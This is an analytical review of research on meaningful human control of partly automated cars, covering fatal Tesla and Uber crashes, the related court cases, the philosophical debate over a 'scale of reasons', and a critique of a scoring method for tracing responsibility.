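In all three crashes, software was steering and controlling the speed, and the maker had assigned the monitoring to a person. If the software hands over, that person must also steer and brake. Every task is assigned at every moment, so a list of who performs which task would not reveal the gap in control. The gap appears only when one asks whether whoever is assigned a task can do it. Calvert and colleagues stress that giving a person the duty to control a vehicle does not give them the ability to do so.

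This is a good argument against relying on the division of tasks, but it doesn't require the theory of meaningful human control. The NTSB had already pointed out in 2017 that people are poor at monitoring automation. It recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to detect inattention. The theory adds the question of whether anyone involved with the vehicle understood its limits and accepted responsibility for them. Calvert and colleagues' answer depends on their premise about disclaimers, the weakest part of their argument.

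### Testing the premises

One failure to brake is weak evidence that a system does not track reasons, because tracking requires only reasonable reliability across a range of situations. A careful driver who once overlooks a cyclist has not stopped responding to reasons. Calvert and colleagues concede that human drivers in control might not have prevented these crashes either. To judge whether a vehicle tracks reasons, we need to know why it failed and whether it would fail again.

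The NTSB's final report on the Florida crash supports the premise more strongly than Calvert and colleagues did. According to the report, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, tested a Tesla on a track and found that it avoided most rear-end collisions but did not respond effectively to vehicles crossing its path. The failure would therefore recur, whereas an impaired sensor could have been a one-off fault in a system that usually works. The tests also show that a car can respond to one good reason for braking and not to another, so it makes little sense to say that it tracks or fails to track reasons in general.

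The Uber vehicle also failed because of its design, but that design did respond to its developers' reasons. Uber's engineers wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms, so the software held back the brakes. This put the developers' reasons ahead of Herzberg's, and the definition of tracking does not specify whose should prevail. The Florida car likewise kept to the speed its driver had chosen, though the team examined that driver's more general goals separately. Calvert and colleagues allow that the systems may "in some sense" have tracked the drivers' reasons, but they record a failure in their table of results. The premise has hardly any support in the California crash, whose cause is unknown.

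Good evidence supports the premise about drivers, but it concerns their performance, while tracing as first defined concerns their understanding. Calvert and colleagues connect the two by requiring that a driver both know what the system can do and have the skill to use it correctly. Without the skill requirement, a driver who knows that their attention will wander after twenty minutes would satisfy the first half of tracing.

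The Uber operator is a difficult case for this premise. Uber had trained her, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor. She had placed her phone in the centre console before setting off, so one can trace the crash to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account. But the NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had left her to do a tedious job alone. She could have watched the road that night, but that doesn't mean a company can expect its operators to do so on every shift.

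A disclaimer does not show that a company fails to understand its moral role, and may show the opposite, because a company that expected no blame would have little reason to write one. Tracing also concerns particular people, and a company's legal strategy is weak evidence of what its engineers or managers think. Anyone "in a position to understand" that others may blame them meets the condition, so the people who decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency brakes would surely qualify.

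Calvert and colleagues would have a better case if they argued that the makers understood their role but did not act on it. Uber seldom used the cameras pointed at its operators to monitor them. Tesla advised against using Autopilot on roads like the one in Florida but let drivers switch it on there. This inaction would fail the stricter reading of tracing, which requires people to be motivated to prevent harm. The vehicles would still lack meaningful human control, because tracking failed. But there would be no responsibility gap, because there would be people to blame.

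Calvert and colleagues extend their conclusion to all vehicles at SAE levels 1 to 3, arguing that these share the same arrangement of vehicle and driver. Three crashes cannot support that conclusion, because the researchers chose well-publicised failures, which leaves out every case where a driver stepped in on time and prevented a crash. By their own account, people had already driven many hundreds of millions of miles at level 2 or above.

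None of the three vehicles was a level 1 or level 3 car. At level 1, the driver still either steers or controls the speed, as well as monitoring. At level 3, the system is designed to let the driver stop paying attention. Calvert and colleagues classify the Uber vehicle as level 2, but it sounds more like a level 4 system under test. Its software did all the driving on mapped routes, and it had an operator because it was still under development.

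Manufacturers' designs are better evidence than the crashes of how common the gap was at level 2. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, none reported emergency brakes designed for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016. Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo all sold level 2 cars that, like Tesla's, judged a driver's attention by the force of their hands on the wheel. The NTSB considered this a poor measure, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 instead used a camera to track the driver's head position. The gap was probably common at level 2, but whether a given car has it depends on its design. In their conclusions, Calvert and colleagues are more careful and claim to have demonstrated only a "potential gap".

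### How courts have divided responsibility

In Arizona, only the operator faced criminal punishment. Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the television show played, according to Fox News. The state assigned no blame to Uber, as the human-factors site Visual Expert notes, although the NTSB had also found serious failings in the company.

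A Florida jury divided responsibility differently in a case over another Tesla crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault because he was distracted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025).

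On 1 August 2025, the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It found that Tesla's technology had allowed him to take his eyes off the road and had then failed to warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. The jury set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and does not have to pay his share under the verdict, according to Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

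By Calvert and colleagues' reasoning, neither McGee nor Tesla would have had meaningful control of the car, yet the jury held both responsible. The two conclusions are consistent, because people can be to blame for allowing a situation in which nobody has control. The punitive damages are harder to reconcile with the premise about makers. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury's instructions described gross negligence as conscious disregard for people's safety and told jurors to consider what Tesla knew about the danger. The award suggests that jurors thought the company understood the risk and accepted it. A jury's view of legal liability does not settle a question in moral philosophy, but this jury heard evidence about the company's conduct, whereas Calvert and colleagues inferred its attitude from disclaimers.

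Tesla disputes the amount as well as the verdict. It says a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the limit applies to the full compensation, which would leave the award unchanged (Michigan Public, 2025). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to cancel the award or at least cut the punitive part, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

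Tesla has settled other fatal cases before they reached a jury. In one, a Model S with Autopilot on hit a fire engine at about 70 mph in California in 2023, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and had allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. That ruling bears on the first half of tracing, because a maker that misleads drivers about what a car can do makes the car harder for them to understand. The terms of the settlement are confidential.

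## Dual-mode cars and the scale of reasons (2019)

A car can respond to one of its driver's reasons while failing to respond to another. The Tesla in Florida kept to the speed its driver had set but drove him under a trailer. Whether a car meets the tracking condition therefore depends on which reasons count, and the theory had left that open. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) proposed ordering reasons on a scale, from a driver's intention to turn the wheel to the values of a whole society. They developed the scale for dual-mode vehicles such as the Tesla Model S.

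Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had proposed tracking and tracing as conditions that a system must meet. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also loosened these into criteria, which a system can satisfy to a greater or lesser extent and which designers can aim for. They feared that designers with no framework for comparing reasons would choose the "relevant" ones arbitrarily.

### Michon's levels of driving

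Traffic psychologists often divide driving into three levels, following the psychologist John Michon. Kuiken and Heijer (1995) describe them in *Driver support systems and traffic safety*, written for the road safety institute SWOV. At the strategic level, drivers prepare the journey and choose a route. At the tactical level, they manoeuvre in response to the road and other traffic, for instance by keeping more distance in fog. At the operational level, they carry out these manoeuvres with the wheel and pedals. Higher levels constrain lower ones, so the route determines which exit to take, and the exit determines when to turn the wheel.

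Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turn this description into a definition of control: an agent controls a vehicle to the extent that the vehicle responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. They raise two objections to it.

One complaint is that the definition demands too little. Someone who types in a destination and falls asleep would be in control at the strategic level, because the car goes where they want. Yet this person controls the car only loosely and may not understand how it carries out the plan. The other complaint is that the definition fits software as well as people. As long as the car does what its software commands, the software has operational control. Only people can be responsible for a crash, so a definition of control that doesn't distinguish them from software can leave a responsibility gap unnoticed.

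Both complaints concern a definition that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio made themselves. They admit it is unclear how far Michon's levels, which describe what drivers do, amount to a general notion of control. Kuiken and Heijer use the levels more modestly, to sort drivers' errors and so find out whether a support system helps with navigation, manoeuvring or handling. The complaints still matter because a manufacturer could easily cite the passenger's choice of destination as proof that a human is in control.

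### Ideas from the philosophy of action

To extend Michon's levels beyond the driver, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio turned to philosophers who had studied how reasons relate to actions. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that intentions can lie at different distances from an action. A person can open a door intentionally, enter a flat with the intention of stealing, or intend to see a film tonight without having done anything yet. Michael Bratman added that intentions about the future usually belong to plans, which people use to coordinate their actions over time and do not readily reconsider. The terms "proximal" and "distal", which the team had already used for truck platoons, come from Alfred Mele.

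Joseph Raz argued that reasons include rules and norms as well as one person's plans, because rules and norms structure more immediate intentions much as plans do. Under Donald Davidson's "accordion effect," one can describe the same action narrowly or broadly, depending on how many of the reasons behind it one includes.

These philosophers wanted to make sense of what people do, while Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the same structure to relate human reasons to the behaviour of a system that includes machines. They rely on another of Anscombe's points, that an intention matters because it explains an action rationally, whatever its role as a physical cause. An engineer's intention that a car should brake for pedestrians can explain why the car brakes years later, when the engineer is asleep. In *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, Mecacci,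 Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023) accordingly base meaningful human control on a rational relation rather than on a person's direct causal intervention.

However, a reason can help to explain behaviour without giving anyone control over it. A company's wish to sell cars helps to explain almost everything its cars do, but it hardly gives the company control over each turn of the wheel. Control also requires the behaviour to change when the reason changes, as in the original tracking condition.

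### Building the scale

The scale orders reasons by how closely they influence what the system does. A society's values, such as the protection of life, are at the far end. Norms come next, including the traffic laws through which a government expresses its reasons. Norms limit the plans that individual people make, such as driving home after work. Momentary intentions, such as the intention to brake, are nearest to the behaviour. The scale is continuous, and one can divide it into more or fewer classes to suit the case.

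Drivers and other users tend to hold the more proximal reasons, and governments and societies the more distal ones. Roads and signs are also relevant because they reflect the intentions of the people who designed them. When a car detects a red light and stops, it is responding to those people's intentions.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the scale with a car that steers right to leave a motorway. The reasons in their example go only as far as the driver's career. The first two rows of the table add the norms and values that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place beyond individual plans.

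| Reason | Kind of reason | Michon's level | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| To keep people on the road safe | Value | None | Society |
| To leave motorways only by the exit lane | Norm | None | Lawmaker |
| To do well at work | General goal | None | Driver |
| To go to bed early and be rested tomorrow | Plan | None | Driver |
| To go home | Plan | Strategic | Driver |
| To take this exit | Intention | Tactical | Driver |
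| To steer right now | Proximal intention | Operational | Driver |

All seven reasons can explain the same turn of the steering wheel. A car that responds only to the last reason is an ordinary car. To respond to the driver's plan to go home, the car must also find the exit. To respond to the lawmaker's reasons, it must reach the exit without cutting across the verge.

A reason is more proximal the closer it is in time to the behaviour and the simpler it is. The plan to go home consists of many smaller intentions, down to each turn and change of speed, while the intention to brake contains few, if any, smaller ones. Distal reasons affect the car's behaviour only through more proximal ones.

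People can have a plan without having the smaller intentions that carry it out. Bus passengers want to be in town by nine but have no view on when the driver should brake. In a driverless car, perhaps nobody intends a particular turn of the wheel. Software fills in the near end of the scale, and it has no reasons of its own for which anyone could hold it responsible. The scale is most useful here for showing where a human intention is missing, because that raises the question of whose plan or rule the software is carrying out.

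The scale depends only on the order of the reasons, not on how long the system takes to respond. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars whose operator on Earth wants to steer away from a crater. The vehicle turns about 14 minutes later. The intention to steer is still more proximal than the plan to explore the area beyond the crater, because the delay adds the same amount of time to both. The scale can therefore also include the reasons of programmers, who decide how a car should brake long before it does.

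The delay does not change the order, but it can make a command arrive too late, as it will if the operator notices the crater one minute before the vehicle reaches it. Tracking a reason depends on responding to it in time, which the scale does not measure.

### The 2016 crash on the scale

Earlier discussions of the Florida crash were mainly about tracing, meaning whether the driver understood the car, his own limits and his responsibility. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask which of the driver's reasons the car could respond to.

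The car responded well to the driver's proximal reasons. Such a car turns when the driver turns the wheel, and its automation gives way when the driver touches the controls. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that if he had braked in time, the car would have stopped before the trailer. In an old-fashioned car, that would be enough for meaningful human control. But this driver had also handed over the steering and speed, and he still wanted to arrive safely. Once he stopped paying attention, he was no longer working toward that goal himself, and the car could not reliably do it for him.

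The car failed in two ways. It did not detect the truck crossing its path, so it could not avoid the crash by itself. Before that, it had not recognised that the driver was in no state to step in, so it did not change its strategy. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car whose driver does not react to repeated warnings should gradually slow down and stop in the emergency lane. This would serve the driver's general plan, and that of everyone else on the road, without requiring the car to recognise every possible obstacle.

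The remedy is sensible, but it depends on how the car determines that a driver has stopped paying attention. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio relied on press reports and assumed that the driver had not touched the controls for a long time. But he had set the speed less than two minutes before the crash and had occasionally held the wheel, so a car that stops only when a driver ignores every warning might have driven on. The car would have needed the better measure of attention that the NTSB recommended to respond to his plan to arrive safely.

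Stopping also has drawbacks. It means giving up the plan to get home tonight in order to get home unharmed, and a stationary car can be a hazard where there is no emergency lane. Few drivers would object, but stopping still involves a choice between two of their distal reasons.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that tracking people's plans better requires better automation, much as the team had found for truck platoons. A car that responds only to the pedals can follow the driver's plans only if the driver never lapses.

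### Whose reasons should prevail

Once a car can respond to many reasons, it needs a way to choose among them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer two rules, for "imaginary—yet quite imaginable—technology":

1. Follow a proximal reason unless a more distal one stands against it.
2. Respond to the most proximal reason that the first rule allows.

Two stories illustrate the rules. In the first, Lucy is driving home by hand on a foggy night because she distrusts the autopilot. Her car beeps, cuts the engine and swerves gently around a wreck that she has not seen. She would have kept straight on, but that conflicts with her plan to get home safely, so the car acts on the plan. Until then it lets her drive, because no more distal reason conflicts with her doing so. If a law had banned driving by hand, the car would have prevented it from the start.

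Her neighbour, driving home on autopilot after a long day at work, comes to the same wreck. He knows he ought to help but does not feel like it. When the car begins to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator, but the wheel and pedals no longer work. The car parks itself with its hazard lights on, and a voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help while the car calls the emergency services. The legal duty to rescue takes priority because it is more distal than his plan to go home.

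The second story shows how much power the rules can take from a driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say they are not campaigning for such cars. The two rules express one possible policy, which favours safety and social rules over individual freedom. A designer could write other rules that give more weight to what the driver wants now. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that cars should respond to some distal reasons of their drivers and some of other people, as reflected in moral and legal norms, but "reasonable persons and policy-makers may disagree" about which ones.

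They also consider the objection that no car is intelligent enough to recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. They reply that the system includes people and roads as well as the car, so the car need not understand everything. A designer can build a response to a reason into the technology beforehand. This works for conflicts that somebody has foreseen, such as a driver who falls asleep. It works less well for Lucy's neighbour, because the car has to tell a wreck with injured people from one that the police are already handling.

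A more basic difficulty is that distance on the scale is not the same as importance. Mecacci and colleagues mention swerving over a solid line to avoid a collision as an acceptable way to break a traffic rule. Under the two rules, the driver's intention to swerve conflicts with the traffic law, which is more distal, so the car must not respond to that intention. Keeping to the law conflicts with the protection of life, which is more distal still, so the car must not keep to the law either. It is left with only the value of protecting life and has to work out what to do, which is the kind of judgement the rules were supposed to supply.

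The order of reasons is also uncertain when they belong to different people. A driver's career may last forty years, and a speed limit at roadworks may last a week. By time and complexity, the career is the more distal reason, so under the rules an ambitious driver could speed past the workers. To avoid this, one has to rank laws above personal goals because they are laws. That may be right, but it is a judgement about authority that neither time nor complexity supports. Mecacci and colleagues later came closer to admitting this when they called proximity an "abstract, and fairly normative, unit of measurement".

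Drivers also change their minds. A driver heading home might take an exit on impulse to visit a friend, or drift towards it half asleep. The driver turns the wheel in the same way in both cases, but has given up the plan to go home only in the first. A car that always keeps to the original plan would stop the driver from changing it.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that reasons may have no common measure. He takes an example from Raz, on whose work the scale partly rests: a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better, yet that the two are not equally good. Kozlovski argues that giving such reasons a "proximity value" would require inventing a unit that may not exist.

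This objection is too harsh on the scale, which orders reasons by how directly they bear on behaviour and is not meant to weigh them. It is fair to the two rules, because they turn that order into an order of priority. The rules also don't settle conflicts between equally distal reasons, such as a city's wish for both safe streets and fast ambulances. Not everyone at Delft shares Kozlovski's doubt about numbers. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) argues that designers need ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons.

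### Veluwenkamp's objection

The scale consists of intentions, plans, goals, norms and values. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), a Delft philosopher, none of these is strictly speaking a reason. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* he distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, which philosophers often describe as a belief together with a desire.

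A person can have a motivating reason without a normative one. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has only a motivating reason. She could also be right about the weather but wrong about what it gives her reason to do. Such mistakes can occur anywhere on the scale, so proximal reasons cannot be equated with motivating ones, or distal reasons with normative ones. A driver may be wrong about a proximal reason, such as that this is the way to the exit, or about a distal one, such as that going home early will help their career.

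Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons because the theory of responsibility behind it does. Fischer and Ravizza, from whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea, wanted to explain why some people are not responsible for what they do. A drug addict with irresistible desires acts on motivating reasons, since she wants a high and believes the drug will provide it. But she lacks control, because she cannot respond to her good reasons to stop. A machine that followed her desires would give her no more control.

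The Florida crash fits this argument well. The driver did nothing to avoid the truck, and if he did not notice it, he had no motivating reason to brake. The truck was still a strong reason to brake, but a car that tracked only his immediate intentions would have driven on.

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper draws an unwelcome consequence. It uses Thomas Nagel's distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. If I should visit my mother because she is *my* mother, the reason is agent-relative, since it refers to me. If I should visit her because this would produce happiness, the reason is agent-neutral and applies to anybody who could produce as much. Classical utilitarians hold that all moral reasons are of the neutral kind. The argument then runs:

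1. Meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot play that part.
4. Meaningful human control is therefore incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

Veluwenkamp supports the first premise by imagining a definition on which a weapon is under control whenever it minimises casualties. That is a worthy goal, but if the weapon kills somebody unjustly, the definition does not help identify who should answer for it. He supports the second premise by quoting the Delft researchers. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that identifying who holds which reasons helps to determine who is in control, and in the platoon paper, a driver is responsible to the extent that the truck responds to the driver's intentions.

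The third premise follows from what "agent-neutral" means. If a fact is a reason for the operator, it is equally a reason for the designer, so no set of reasons belongs to only one of them. We therefore cannot find the responsible person by asking whose reasons the car tracked. Motivating reasons avoid this problem because each belief or desire belongs to a particular person.

A utilitarian could answer that people still differ in what they can do. Only the designer could have given the car better sensors, and only the driver could have braked that afternoon, so the same concern for human life calls for different actions from each. Responsibility can then be divided by asking who could do what and who knew it, but those questions belong to tracing. The reply therefore defends the theory but not the second premise.

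Veluwenkamp describes three options. Defenders of meaningful human control could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would put them in conflict with many ethical theories and with many people who have never studied any. They could keep to motivating reasons, but would need support for the theory from somewhere other than Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could give up the idea that tracking helps to assign responsibility. The system would then have to respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible for it. He finds this last option the most plausible.

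It would change the team's reasoning more than its conclusions. In the Rotterdam case, the platoon leader would be responsible because he knew that his truck set the route and that others would hold him to account, rather than because the trucks followed his plan. The following drivers' excuse would have to rest on what they could notice and do, which was already the stronger argument for them.

### What the Delft authors could answer

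Two papers that the team finished before Veluwenkamp's came out contain part of an answer. Mecacci and colleagues define reasons as anything that motivates or explains an action, but say they are mostly interested in reasons with a moral connotation. Santoni de Sio and colleagues want designers to consider people's intentions "in their moral relevance", meaning insofar as they bear on a moral evaluation of what the system does. This narrows down which intentions count, but it still requires an intention, and a driver who has not seen the truck has no intention to brake.

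The scale itself provides a better reply. The driver did plan to arrive safely, and given that plan and the truck ahead, the car should have braked. Tracking, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first defined it, already required a system to respond to the relevant facts as well as to people's reasons. A car that responds to a sound plan and the relevant facts will usually behave as Veluwenkamp wants. If the plan is bad, responding to the facts does not help, and a law or a value has to overrule the plan. The account then needs a standard for good reasons that does not depend on what the driver happens to want, which concedes much of Veluwenkamp's case.

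Kozlovski defends the broad usage on practical grounds. He treats "reasons" as a placeholder that lets designers decide, case by case, whether goals, preferences or norms matter most. A car that tracked only normative reasons could rightly refuse to help its user take revenge by running over a neighbour's flower bed. But it might also refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino to lose his child's college fund, and Kozlovski doubts that a car should prevent that trip, even though it is a terrible idea.

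Veluwenkamp could reply that respect for people's choices is itself a normative reason, and often a strong one. The car should then take the gambler to the casino because the decision is his, whether or not it is a good one. This reply is reasonable, but it makes people's actual intentions relevant again, since the car has to respond to a choice to respect it.

The authors could also point out that no car has direct access to good reasons. It can detect a truck, but engineers and lawmakers have to decide in advance that a truck is a reason to brake and that a passenger's gambling is not something the car should respond to. They can be as wrong about this as Alida was about the rain. A car built to track normative reasons would in practice track what these people believe are good reasons, so designers would still have to settle whose judgement it follows. Delft engineers have kept the broad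 usage. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) still defines the reasons that a vehicle should track as people's values, intentions and expectations.

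## Scoring whether responsibility can be traced to a person (2019–2020)

If tracing alone determines who is responsible for a vehicle, as Veluwenkamp suggested, people need a way to tell how well a vehicle meets the tracing condition. The original definition doesn't help much in borderline cases, because most people involved with an automated car have some understanding of what it can do and of their own responsibility for it. In *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to score this understanding. They divided the driving system into components to follow the chain of control through it, and used a table called the evaluation cascade to rate the people involved.

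### The components of a driving system

The components fall into four categories: vehicle, driver, infrastructure and environment. Calvert and colleagues concentrated on the vehicle and the driver. They took the components from existing research on subjects such as sensors, driving skill and roads for automated cars.

For a car that keeps its lane on the motorway, the camera and steering software belong to the vehicle, the painted lines to the infrastructure, and low sun or heavy rain to the environment. The driver's task is to watch the road and correct the car. If the car drifts out of its lane, an investigator can ask which of these components failed and who was in charge of it. For example, a road authority may have let the painted lines wear away.

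Components also affect one another in sequence. In their 2021 platoon paper, Calvert and colleagues give the example of a driver turning the steering wheel, which moves a shaft and a rack that turn the road wheels. A more distant chain includes the designers who built an automated car to obey a passenger's command to go somewhere. The team also used the components to work out which tasks an automated vehicle leaves to people and what skills those tasks require. The intended users were vehicle manufacturers, software developers, parts designers, and the authorities that license vehicles and drivers.

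A list of components does not by itself identify the responsible people. One camera may involve a supplier, the engineer who chose it, the manager who approved the choice and the official who accepted the car. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes responsibility for automated driving as potentially dispersed among government, regulatory bodies, manufacturers and the driver. Assessors have to decide which people to rate, and their choice can change the result.

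### How the cascade works

The cascade has four rows, which Santoni de Sio and colleagues call aspects:

| Aspect | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|
| Operational control | How far an agent is steering, braking and accelerating |
| Human involvement | How far a human agent is involved |
| Understanding and use | How well that agent can understand and use the system |
| Moral responsibility | How well the agent can understand their moral responsibility for the system |

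The last two aspects together make up the tracing condition. The table includes operational control because there is nothing to trace unless something is operating the vehicle, and it includes human involvement because meaningful human control requires a human by definition.

Each agent receives a score from 0 to 5 on each aspect. The assessor then works down the table:

1. For each aspect, take the highest score that any human agent received.
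2. For operational control, this is the "critical score".
3. For each later aspect, compare its highest score with the critical score carried down from the row above. The lower of the two becomes the new critical score.
4. The critical score for moral responsibility is the final result.

Suppose the highest scores are 4, 5, 3 and 4. The critical scores are then 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the final result is 3. A high score cannot make up for a lower one earlier in the sequence, so the critical score stays at 4 despite the 5 for human involvement, and at 3 despite the final 4.

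Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the highest score any agent receives for each aspect, because control may already be guaranteed if one agent performs that aspect perfectly. They then carry forward the lower of these scores, because every aspect is necessary. For example, a driver who feels fully responsible for a car but has no idea how it works does not have meaningful control of it.

The final result is the lowest of the four highest scores, so an assessor could take the rows in any order and get the same answer. The given order saves work, because an assessor who finds that no human is involved can stop there. Santoni de Sio and colleagues call the tracing condition suitable for a "Markov style approach". The table contains no probabilities, so in the cascade this can only mean that each step depends on the score carried down and the new score.

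Taken literally, the rule counts only the scores of human agents, so a driverless taxi would score 0 for operational control and therefore 0 overall, no matter how well its makers understood it. But the theory was designed to allow meaningful human control with nobody at the wheel. The published example avoids the zero score by crediting the software with operational control.

### The dual-mode example

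Calvert and colleagues demonstrated the cascade on a dual-mode car. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe the situation as one in which an inattentive driver struggles to retake control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report these scores:

| Aspect | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Operational control | 5 |
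| Human involvement | 4 |
| Understanding and use | 2 |
| Moral responsibility | 2 |
| Final result | 2 |

They attribute the 5 and the 4 to the automated driving control system, which consists of the vehicle's sensors, software and control algorithms. The 5 makes sense because the software was driving. The 4 for human involvement is harder to explain, unless it stands for the people who designed the software.

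The score of 2 for understanding and use is lower than it may seem, because the highest human score counts and so nobody in the assessment can have scored more than 2. If the assessors rated the car's engineers, even the engineers got no more than 2. That would be harsh if the aspect concerned only how the software works. It is more plausible if the aspect concerns what happens when ordinary drivers use the car, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues do describe it as a "far-reaching understanding" of the system's effects and function in practice. If the assessors left the engineers out, the score mostly reflects the driver and says little about the rest of the system.

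The 2 for moral responsibility is less informative. If it is a critical score, like the two at the top of the table, it would be 2 whether the best score on that aspect was 2, 3, 4 or 5. A driver who knew that others would blame them would then get the same 2 as one who had hardly thought about it. Both drivers need a car that is easier to understand and use, but the second also needs to know what they have to answer for.

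Santoni de Sio and colleagues conclude that the example "clearly highlights" the challenges designers face in building meaningful human control into vehicles. The example illustrates this view but adds no evidence for it, because it assumes a driver who is inattentive and struggles to take over. A low score for understanding and use was therefore to be expected.

### Two people with half the understanding each

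A more serious flaw in the rule appears when the assessor rates more than one person. Suppose a car scores 5 for both operational control and human involvement. Its driver accepts responsibility for whatever the car does but barely understands it. Its designer knows the car thoroughly but thinks accidents are the driver's responsibility.

| | Understanding and use | Moral responsibility | Lower of the two |
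|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Designer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest score | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The cascade combines the designer's 5 for understanding with the driver's 5 for responsibility and gives the car a perfect 5, even though neither person meets both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used programmers and commanders in the same position to illustrate a responsibility gap. If we instead rated each person by their lower score and gave the car the highest of those ratings, it would get 1.

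The cascade can never give a lower result than this person-by-person method, because nobody's lower score can exceed the highest score on either aspect, so any error favours the car. In the worst case, one person scores 0 and 5 and the other scores 5 and 0, and the cascade gives 5 while the person-by-person method gives 0. The two methods agree on these aspects if the assessor rates only one person, or if the same person has the highest score on both. If the dual-mode example included several people, the person-by-person method could give 2, 1 or 0 instead of the cascade's final 2.

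The flaw also makes the cascade conflict with the team's own analysis of the Tesla and Uber crashes, which found that the makers met only the understanding half of tracing and the drivers only the responsibility half. If these judgements are entered in the cascade, the vehicles score well on tracing, because the high score for understanding comes from the makers and the high score for responsibility comes from the drivers.

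As published, the cascade takes the highest score separately for each aspect, and no step checks whether the scores belong to the same person. Santoni de Sio and colleagues do describe understanding and use as an ability of "that agent", which suggests that the assessor should follow the same person down the table. They also repeat that at least one person must meet both halves of tracing. They present the cascade as a way to expose deficiencies in traceability, but it would miss cases in which no single person meets both halves.

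The rule isn't needed to account for people pooling their knowledge. If the designer writes a clear warning and the driver reads it, for instance, the driver's own score for understanding should go up, so there is no need to use the designer's score instead.

Even when people are rated one by one, one person's high scores can hide another's low score. If a safety engineer scores 5 on both aspects, the car scores 5 under both methods, even if the driver who has to supervise it still scores 1 for understanding. This weakness comes from the tracing condition, which requires only one suitable person. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wrote that designing for tracing means ensuring that the different people along the chain can do their tasks and know their responsibility. An assessor who followed that advice would rate each person on their own tasks and report the weakest result.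 The core components would help identify those tasks. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no driving task and would not lower the score, but a level 2 driver who cannot supervise the car would.

### Who gives the scores

According to Santoni de Sio and colleagues, the cascade would typically be used by policy-makers and engineers, who can expand and refine it to suit their needs. The researchers acknowledge that the scores rest on subjective evaluation, but do not report whether different assessors gave the same case the same scores.

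Evaluators are likely to disagree. An engineer might give a driver 4 for understanding and use because the driver can explain the manual, while a psychologist might give the same driver 1 because people who only monitor tend to react late. Both scores are defensible, since the aspect combines what people know with what they can do. Verhagen and colleagues later scored knowledge and ability separately in a version of the cascade for firefighting robots, and counted the lower score.

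The result depends on the weakest aspect, so disagreements about that aspect matter most. In the dual-mode example, an assessor who gave 4 instead of 5 for operational control would still arrive at 2. One who gave 3 for understanding and use could arrive at 3, depending on the score for moral responsibility. The weakest aspects in this example are also the hardest to observe, since it is easier to see whether software is steering than whether a person understands what they may have to answer for.

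Picking the highest or lowest score requires only that scores have an order, so the rule avoids the dubious step of averaging ratings. But it compares scores across aspects, so it assumes that a 2 for understanding is as bad as a 2 for moral responsibility, which is another judgement that assessors may not share.

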